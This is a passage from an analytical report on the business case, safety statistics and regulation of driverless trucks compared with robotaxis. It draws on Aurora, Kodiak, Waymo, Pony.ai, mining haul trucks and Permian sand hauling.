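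The per-car figure excludes the costs of research at headquarters, opening new cities and expanding abroad. With those included, Pony.ai still loses money. Its gross profit in the third quarter was $7.9 million and its operating expenses were $76.6 million, so gross profit would have to rise almost tenfold to cover them. Revenue grew partly because Pony.ai sold cars to partners, who now bear the risk of low ridership. In the first nine months of 2026, product sales grew 124.5% and service revenue grew 66.0%.

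Pony.ai also hauls freight, and for years its trucks earned more than its robotaxis. In 2024 the trucks brought in $40.4 million and the robotaxis $7.3 million. Trucks still provided 45.1% of revenue in 2025, mostly through work for Sinotrans, a large Chinese logistics company. This revenue shows that freight is an easier business to enter than ride-hailing, but not that removing the driver has paid for itself, because shippers pay for the haul whether or not somebody is in the cab.

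Two other Chinese companies are also growing. Baidu's Apollo Go reached 30 cities by October 2026, and its driverless orders in Shenzhen rose about 170% in one quarter. WeRide had more than 1,800 robotaxis at the end of July. The companies count their fleets differently, so the comparison is rough, but each of these two fleets is many times the size of Aurora's.

Tesla is trying to cut hardware costs by relying on cameras alone, without lidar. It opened a limited robotaxi service in Austin in 2025, but Stumpf writes that the service isn't close to Waymo's scale. At the Cybercab's price of $29,990, a car driven 60,000 miles a year would cost about 13 cents a mile over five years, a quarter of what an Ojai costs. Rival developers argue that cameras alone are less safe. If Tesla proves them wrong, the robotaxi would pay back sooner than any truck, and the private car's kit would become cheap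 as well.

### Why Waymo put trucks aside

Waymo was also developing driverless trucks, which it began testing in 2017. It later ran a freight business called Waymo Via, which hauled trial loads for carriers such as J.B. Hunt. Daimler Truck was developing a tractor for Waymo with backup brakes and steering. In July 2023 Waymo said it would concentrate on ride-hailing, delay its commercial plans for trucks and stop most of the technical work on them.

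Waymo's co-chief executives, Tekedra Mawakana and Dmitri Dolgov, gave the growth and commercial promise of ride-hailing as the reason. Waymo was already selling driverless rides in Phoenix, and about two weeks later California's regulator allowed it to charge for them at any hour throughout San Francisco. The executives added that what Waymo learned about driving cars on freeways would later carry over to trucks. Waymo also kept working with Daimler Truck on the tractor.

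The timing suggests money mattered as well. Waymo had cut more than 200 jobs earlier that year, and technology companies generally were under pressure to spend less. A truck program needed its own vehicle, longer-range sensors, test routes and safety case before it could earn any driverless revenue. Dropping it let Waymo focus its engineers on its robotaxi service, which was already operating.

Waymo's decision was about recovering research spending and when to launch, and it doesn't show that a driverless truck would pay back more slowly than a robotaxi. Still, Waymo had worked on both vehicles with the same software, so its choice is better evidence about readiness than a forecast from a company that builds only one. Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project before it became Waymo, chose differently and put trucks first at Aurora.

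### Which cars the trucks were supposed to beat

Driverless passenger cars, in the form of robotaxis, reached commercial scale before driverless trucks. Waymo's cars drive about 550,000 miles a day, more than the 440,000 miles Aurora's driverless trucks had covered in total by the end of June 2026.

The prediction that trucks would pay off before private cars has held up. Nearly all the driverless cars on the road belong to companies, as one would expect from the premises about paid labour, mileage and fleet buyers. A car can earn back its cost when it replaces a paid driver for 3,000 hours a year, but a car of the same size with almost the same equipment can't do so for most households. Freedman, Kim and Muennig drew a similar contrast in health economics in *Autonomous vehicles are cost-effective when used as taxis*. They used Waymo data in a simulation of costs and safety, and found that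 the cars were worth their cost when used as taxis.

Tesla's offer of the Cybercab for private use is the main exception so far. Tesla made the offer before Hirschbach was due to receive any of its trucks, though Atlas already had ten driverless trucks hauling sand. Private cars are therefore close behind trucks in date of sale, but the typical car owner is still far behind in payback.

The more successful robotaxis are, the more they may shorten the time between automation paying off in trucks and in private cars. Large robotaxi orders make sensors and computers cheaper for other cars, and the typical household can justify a retail price of about $13,400 for automation. Trucks gain less because they also need parts of their own.

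### The case for trucks over robotaxis

Freight demand is steadier than ride demand through the day and the week, which is the first reason some people still expect trucks to do better than robotaxis. Riders want cars on Friday evenings and after concerts, so a fleet large enough for those hours sits idle or drives around empty at other times. Hubbard estimates that Waymo's paid rides in California rose 24%, from about 288,000 a week in July and August to 357,000 in September. Many freight customers book ahead, and a load can leave at two in the morning if the warehouse is open, which helps a truck that can run at night. Over several years, however, freight demand can be just as unsteady. Carriers parked trucks in 2025, for example, and an operator has to survive such slow years.

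They also argue that driving skills learned on one highway transfer to the next, while each city is a new problem. This argument was more convincing a few years ago. Waymo opened its service in Tampa, San Diego and Denver on the same day, September 1, 2026 (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month*). It has also had trouble on highways, and stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026 before starting to return to them at the end of July. New cities still cost money, and Waymo's early fleets in Denver and San Antonio numbered only in the dozens. But a trucking developer that wants to avoid transfer hubs has to prepare customers' yards one by one, which is the same kind of work as preparing new cities.

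The third reply is that trucks don't carry passengers, who may leave litter, complain or be asleep on arrival. A robotaxi takes on someone new about every eight miles. On the assumptions used here, though, trucks save little by not carrying people. Remote support and depot work for a robotaxi cost about 17 cents a mile, while remote support, fuelling, inspections and rescues for a truck cost about 20 cents a mile on a 1,000-mile trip and 60 cents on a 230-mile one. A stranded truck may be hours from the nearest technician, but a robotaxi is usually a short drive from its depot. Trucks could have an advantage on the longest routes once they rarely need rescuing.

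Driverless trucking may also become the larger market. Goldman Sachs predicts that it will be worth $560 billion worldwide in 2035, compared with $415 billion for robotaxis, Axios reports. If that forecast is right, truck developers could eventually recover more than robotaxi companies do, though they would start years later, with a few dozen trucks.

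## Safety proof, legal permission and the sites where trucks went first

A self-driving truck saves its owner nothing until its developer is willing to remove the driver and the law allows it. The argument for trucks depends on both happening no later than they do for cars, but so far they have happened later. Robotaxi companies have sold driverless rides for years, while Kodiak and Volvo still had someone in the cab on the highway in late 2026.

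### A simpler road and a harder vehicle

Highway traffic moves in one direction, with no crossings and hardly any pedestrians, so the software has fewer things to recognize than it does in a city. The difficulty comes from the truck itself, because kinetic energy grows with mass and with the square of speed. A loaded 80,000-pound truck at 65 miles an hour carries about 94 times the energy of a 4,000-pound car at 30. In ideal conditions, the truck needs about 525 feet to stop from 65 miles an hour, compared with about 316 feet for a car.

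Human drivers also misjudge this. FreightWaves' *NTSB says trucker in deadly Texas crash didn’t stop for slowed traffic* describes a March 2025 crash in Austin in which a semi-truck ran into slowed traffic on Interstate 35. Five people died, four of them in a car the truck hit from behind. The best safety argument for driverless trucks is that a computer never gets tired or distracted, so it ought to prevent many crashes like this one. But a computer that fails to detect a line of stopped cars would cause a crash just as bad.

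A driverless vehicle also needs somewhere to stop when something breaks. A robotaxi on a 25-mile-an-hour street can pull over or, at worst, block a lane, but stopping in a highway lane can kill people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated a 2024 crash on Interstate 10 in San Antonio in which a Ford with its driver-assistance system switched on hit a Honda standing in the center lane, killing the Honda's driver. A truck about 70 feet long therefore has to reach the shoulder even after one of its main systems has failed, but some bridges and construction zones have no shoulder.

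Steering errors also leave little time for correction. In April 2022 a TuSimple truck driving itself under supervision turned sharply left across a lane of Interstate 10 in Arizona. Nobody was hurt. According to FreightWaves' *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash*, the federal trucking regulator closed its investigation without a penalty, and the federal car-safety agency declined to open one.

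Waymo's recent trouble suggests that highways are harder to automate than some people think. On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's cars from the state's freeways because they had repeatedly driven into construction zones, CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports. The department called the freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Although the order covered only California, Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market, its second such halt of the year.

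Urmson's point that a mile of freeway in Texas is much like a mile in Minnesota doesn't hold for roadworks, which change the lanes from week to week. A 1,000-mile trip is likely to pass through several. Waymo's cars can keep earning fares on city streets while they are off the freeway, but the same order from a regulator would stop a trucking company's whole long-haul fleet.

### How many miles would prove a truck safe

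Ezzy puts the deaths in American large-truck crashes at 5,900 in 2022. Large trucks drive roughly 330 billion miles a year, so that is about 1.8 deaths per 100 million miles. If r is the death rate per mile, and each death counts as a separate crash, the chance of driving n miles without one is

chance of no deaths = e^(−r × n)

To be 95% confident that a driverless truck is at least as safe as the average truck, a developer would need so many miles without a death that an average truck would have had only a 5% chance of matching the record. That happens when r × n is about 3, so

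miles needed = 3 / r = 3 / 0.000000018 ≈ 167 million

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the same calculation in 2016 for all American driving and got 275 million miles, a higher figure because cars kill fewer people per mile than trucks do.

By June 2026, Aurora's trucks had covered 440,000 driverless miles, about a quarter of one percent of the target. Average human-driven trucks would have had a 99.2% chance of covering the same distance without a death. At the pace of Aurora's first 14 months, reaching the target would take more than 440 years.

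A larger fleet would get there much sooner. The table is based on an assumed fleet of 200 trucks that each drive 150,000 miles a year, or 30 million miles a year in total.

| What the developer wants to show | Miles needed | Time for 200 trucks |
|---|---|---|
| No more injury crashes than the average truck, after a record with none | 8 million | 3 months |
| No more deaths than the average truck, after a record with none | 167 million | 5.6 years |
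| The same, after a record with one death | 263 million | 8.8 years |
| No more deaths than on interstates, if those are half as deadly, after a record with none | 333 million | 11 years |
| Fewer deaths than the average truck, with an 80% chance of success if the driverless truck is really twice as safe | 1.1 billion | 36 years |

The figure in the last row is so large because even a truck twice as safe as the average has only a 22% chance of covering 167 million miles without a death.

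Injuries are the more practical measure. Roughly 120,000 large trucks a year are in crashes that injure someone, about one for every 2.75 million miles. By June, Aurora had driven only about 5% of the eight million miles in the first row, but a fleet of 200 trucks could finish them in one season. But the test is weaker than it looks, because crashes that injure people often differ from those that kill them. A truck could avoid low-speed bumps very well and still fail to see a stopped car at night.

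Robotaxis have far more of this kind of evidence. Waymo's cars add about 50 million driverless miles a quarter, so they cover RAND's 275 million in under a year and a half. This gap is a large part of why trucks are less ready, and it is hard to close because a developer needs many trucks on the road to prove they are safe but would like that proof before deploying so many.

Developers get around the problem with a safety case, a structured argument that the truck is safe enough, with evidence for each step. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks, supervised driving and analysis of what happens when each part fails. Aurora published a 75-page safety report before its launch, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora unveils safety blueprint ahead of driverless truck debut*. Kodiak AI (2026) said in September that its case for long-haul driving was 93% ready. That figure measures progress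 through the company's list of work, not the probability that the truck is safe. A safety case can catch problems long before 167 million miles of driving would, but it covers only the hazards its writers thought of.

A company that goes ahead on this basis has to expect a fatal crash sooner or later, possibly one that somebody else causes. A fleet of 200 trucks, each as safe as the average truck, has about a 42% chance of at least one death in a year. If the trucks are twice as safe, the chance is still about 24%. Interstate driving would lower both figures.

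One bad crash can end a driverless program. General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, lost its California permit in October 2023. One of its cars had hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Regulators also faulted Cruise for leaving the dragging out of its first account. GM stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. A carrier that buys driverless trucks takes on some of this risk, because a crash in another company's fleet could take its own trucks off the road.

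### From the 2025 launch to late 2026

Companies completed single driverless runs years before regular service began. Starsky Robotics sent an empty cab down a Florida highway in 2019 and closed the next year. TuSimple ran a truck with an empty cab in Arizona in 2021. Paxton calls the industry of the early 2020s "a graveyard of failed startups". Aurora first aimed to launch in 2023 but did not begin regular driverless freight between Dallas and Houston until the spring of 2025.

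The table gives a rough history of Aurora's mileage, based on the company's announcements. Its *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) gives the first figure, and Aurora announced the second in February.

| Date | Driverless miles to date | Miles per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Early October 2025 | 100,000 | about 20,000 |
| January 2026 | 250,000 | 38,000 to 50,000 |
| April 2026 | 370,000 | about 40,000 |
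| End of June 2026 | 440,000 | 23,000 to 34,000 |

The monthly pace more than doubled after October, then fell when Aurora moved trucks to testing. Aurora's fleet grew from five trucks in October 2025, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025), to 25 in July 2026. That month Aurora was still aiming for 200 trucks by the end of 2026, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026), but it has since delayed that target to February 2027.

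The new date is achievable if production goes to plan. Aurora needs about 180 more trucks in roughly four months, or 45 a month. Roush aims to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year, or 83 a month, by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner. In July Aurora also forecast $8 million of revenue for the last quarter of 2026, Transport Topics reports. At $2 a mile, that would take four million paid miles in three months, nine times the driverless miles the company had ever covered. Aurora also earns revenue from loads hauled with a person aboard, but the delay makes the forecast hard to meet.

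Aurora's clean safety record covers only collisions that the company attributes to its own system. The national death and injury rates include crashes that other drivers caused, so a fair comparison would count every crash Aurora's trucks were in. Aurora also counts miles with an observer in the cab as driverless, because the observer does none of the driving.

Paccar, which makes Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, asked for those observers because its truck contained prototype parts, so its objection was more to the truck than to Aurora's software. In July 2026, Paccar's chief executive, Preston Feight, told analysts that the company was not yet taking drivers out. A day later, Urmson said the two companies were planning a launch around the third-generation kit, Transport Topics reports. Paccar's trucks are therefore unlikely to run with no one in the cab before that kit goes into production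 in the second half of 2027.

Kodiak will start its long-haul service between Dallas and Houston. *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (Heavy Duty Trucking, 2026) reports that Kodiak's trucks were completing the run in September without the observer having to take over, and that the company planned to remove the observer by the end of the year. On December 1 it was still approaching that step, according to *Inside Kodiak AI’s push toward driverless long-haul freight* (Fisher, 2026).

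Volvo started a service in Texas with partners in the autumn (FleetOwner, *Autonomous notes*, 2026) and expects to run its factory-built trucks without drivers in the first quarter of 2027. If Kodiak and Volvo meet their dates, three developers will have driverless trucks on Texas highways by that spring. Launch dates for driverless trucks have slipped often enough that carriers shouldn't plan their fleets around them.

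### The rules that set the date

American law did little to delay the first driverless trucks. Manufacturers certify for themselves that a new model meets federal safety standards, and the government can order a recall if it finds a defect. In Europe, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. No American standard covers the quality of automated driving, so a driverless truck that keeps its steering wheel, pedals and mirrors can meet the same standards as any other truck.

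States decide who may drive on their roads. Texas has allowed vehicles with nobody aboard since 2017. A 2025 state law requires companies to get authorization, but they certify for themselves that their vehicles can obey traffic law and stop safely if the system fails. About half the states have laws that allow driverless operation in some form. Unlike a robotaxi service in a single city, a long-haul truck needs permission from every state on its route. Texas, New Mexico and Arizona all permit driverless trucks, so Aurora can run from Fort Worth to Phoenix.

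#### Triangles on the shoulder

An old rule about breakdowns has caused more trouble for driverless trucks than any rule about software. When a truck stops on a highway shoulder, its driver has 10 minutes to set out three warning devices, usually reflective triangles. On a divided highway, they go about 10, 100 and 200 feet behind the truck. A truck with nobody aboard can't do this. Aurora sends a team member when a truck needs hands-on help, such as after a tire blowout.

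Sending somebody within 10 minutes would be expensive. At 60 miles an hour, one person can cover 10 miles of road in each direction, so Dallas to Houston would need about 12 posts. Staffing each post day and night at $40 an hour would cost $350,000 a year, and all 12 would cost $4.2 million. Spread over 20 trucks that each drive 150,000 miles a year, that comes to $1.40 a mile, more than the driver costs. With 200 trucks, it would still be 14 cents a mile.

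Aurora and Waymo asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, to accept flashing lights on the cab instead of warning triangles. The agency refused in December 2024, and Aurora sued. In October 2025 the agency granted Aurora a waiver, which federal law limits to three months at a time. Aurora also requested an exemption, which can last up to five years. Trucking groups were opposing that request in June 2026, according to Land Line (2026), the magazine of an association of independent truckers.

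Those drivers have an obvious interest in the outcome, but their point is reasonable. Unlike a light on the cab, a triangle 200 feet back can warn traffic coming around a bend before the truck is in view. But the lights come on at once, and nobody has to walk along a highway at night to set them up.

#### California, Congress and the Teamsters

Until 2026, California banned driverless vehicles over 10,000 pounds from its roads. The rules the DMV proposed in 2025 required a heavy-truck developer to complete 500,000 test miles with a safety driver and then another 500,000 with nobody aboard before it could apply to run a commercial service. Ten trucks that each drive 150,000 miles a year would need four months for each stage. A company that received its first permit in August 2026 would be unlikely to sell driverless haulage in the state before the middle of 2027, even if every application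 were approved quickly.

California matters because the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach handle more containers than any others in the country. Until the state's rules allow commercial driverless service, a human driver has to take over the trailer before the state line on the roughly 370-mile trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles, which adds the cost of another transfer hub.

The AMERICA DRIVES Act, which Representative Vince Fong of California introduced in Congress in 2025, would remove this obstacle. It would let driverless trucks cross state lines under federal rules, override state laws that require a person aboard, and accept warning lights on the cab. If the present Congress ends in January 2027 without passing it, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

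The Teamsters union, which represents many truck drivers, has backed bills in several states that would require a trained person in every heavy driverless truck. California's legislature passed such bills in 2023 and 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. The union sued in 2026 over the DMV's new rules. It argues that a person aboard makes the truck safer and that driverless trucks threaten its members' jobs.

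Requiring a person aboard would have the same effect as Paccar's observers, but across a whole state and with no end date. The carrier would still pay the wage, and the person would need to rest, so the truck would also lose its night hours. Public opinion could help the union. Land Line cites an AAA survey in which more than 60% of Americans said they were afraid of self-driving vehicles. Robotaxis face the same fears, and ride-hailing drivers have protested against them too, but most of those drivers have no union or comparable influence in state capitals.

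### Mines, where nobody had to ask

Mining companies automated their trucks long before anyone tried it on a highway. In 2008 Codelco, Chile's state copper company, and Rio Tinto, an Anglo-Australian miner, began using self-driving Komatsu trucks. Rio Tinto's work in the Pilbara, an iron-ore region of Western Australia, is better known because the company published results.

Rio Tinto estimated that in 2017 each autonomous truck worked about 700 hours more than a conventional one, and that loading and hauling cost about 15% less per unit. Its estimate of the extra hours for 2016 was about 1,000. It had some 80 autonomous trucks by early 2018, about a fifth of its Pilbara haul fleet, and planned to have more than 140 by the end of 2019. The two main suppliers, Komatsu and Caterpillar, have each since put several hundred autonomous trucks into service worldwide.

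Automation adds fewer hours to mine trucks than has been promised for highway trucks. Assuming a conventional mine truck works 5,500 hours a year, the extra 700 hours are a 13% gain. Mines already ran day and night with drivers working in shifts, so automation recovered only the time trucks had lost to shift changes, meals and absences. In this respect a mine truck resembles a long-haul truck with a two-driver team.

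Even a small gain in working hours is valuable on an expensive machine. Suppose a large haul truck costs $4 million, financed at 8% over ten years. That is about $596,000 a year, or $108 an hour if the truck works 5,500 hours a year. Working 700 more hours a year lowers the hourly cost to $96. Automation saves more on wages. If a driver at a remote mine costs $80 an hour, including flights and lodging, automation saves $440,000 a year per truck, five times what it saves on the average highway truck, so a buyer could pay a great deal for the equipment.

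Rio Tinto's 15% saving looks small beside the 44% of a highway truck's cost that goes to the driver, partly because it also covers loading, where people still operated the diggers. Mine trucks also burn so much fuel and wear out such expensive tires that wages make up less of their cost. Rio Tinto's numbers are self-reported, come from sites it chose to automate, and are several years old.

Mines can do without most of the safety proof because the company controls the site. It decides who may enter the haul roads and fits the other vehicles with devices that report their position. The trucks rarely exceed about 40 miles an hour. When the software cannot determine what to do, the truck can stop where it is, and the truck behind it will stop too. Even so, accidents have happened, including a 2014 collision between an autonomous truck and a human-driven water truck at BHP's Jimblebar mine, in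 the same region.

### Sand in the Permian Basin

Hauling sand in the oilfields of west Texas and New Mexico is closer to ordinary trucking. Oil companies pump the sand underground to hold open the cracks that release the oil, and they need deliveries at all hours. Atlas Energy Solutions began hauling some of its sand with Kodiak's driverless trucks in early 2025, on private roads near the wells.

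Automating such a truck can save far more than automating a highway truck, even though it is slow and covers few miles, because the yearly saving depends on hours worked. A truck that runs 20 hours a day for 350 days replaces 7,000 hours of paid time, the work of three or four drivers. At $41 an hour, that saves $287,000 a year, more than three times the $88,400 for the average long-haul truck. A $150,000 kit would pay for itself in about six months, not counting support staff. If the kit lasted 20,000 hours, the design life of Pony.ai's truck kit, it would wear out in under three years but cost only about $61,000 a year.

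Haberler's *Kodiak AI hisseleri yükseldi* (2026), a Turkish report, gives 40,000 hours of paid driverless work for Kodiak in the second quarter of 2026. Ten trucks running nonstop could log only about 21,800 hours in a quarter, so the figure is more likely a running total, unless Kodiak had at least 18 trucks at work. At $41 an hour, 40,000 hours of drivers' time would have cost about $1.6 million.

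Only part of this experience carries over to the highway. Kodiak has learned to keep trucks running in dust and heat, and Atlas has learned to schedule them. But at an assumed 20 miles an hour, 40,000 hours is 800,000 miles, and those slow miles are little evidence of how well a truck stops from 65 miles an hour on Interstate 45. Kodiak has had a paying driverless customer for nearly two years but still has an observer in its highway trucks, which is a fair indication of how much more proof public roads require. Demand for sand also rises and falls with the price of oil, so a truck equipped for one basin may have no work there a few years later.

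Aurora's sand route for Detmar combines the two settings. The customer needs sand around the clock, as a mine needs ore moved, but the trucks share the road with ordinary traffic. A company announcement on Business Wire describes the route as the first autonomous hauling of this kind of sand on public roads in the Permian Basin. At 600 miles a day for 350 days, one truck would cover 210,000 miles a year and replace driving that would cost about $216,000 at the average wage. There is enough freight to fill the truck, so the saving is limited by weather, breakdowns and how far the public and regulators trust a truck with no one in the cab.
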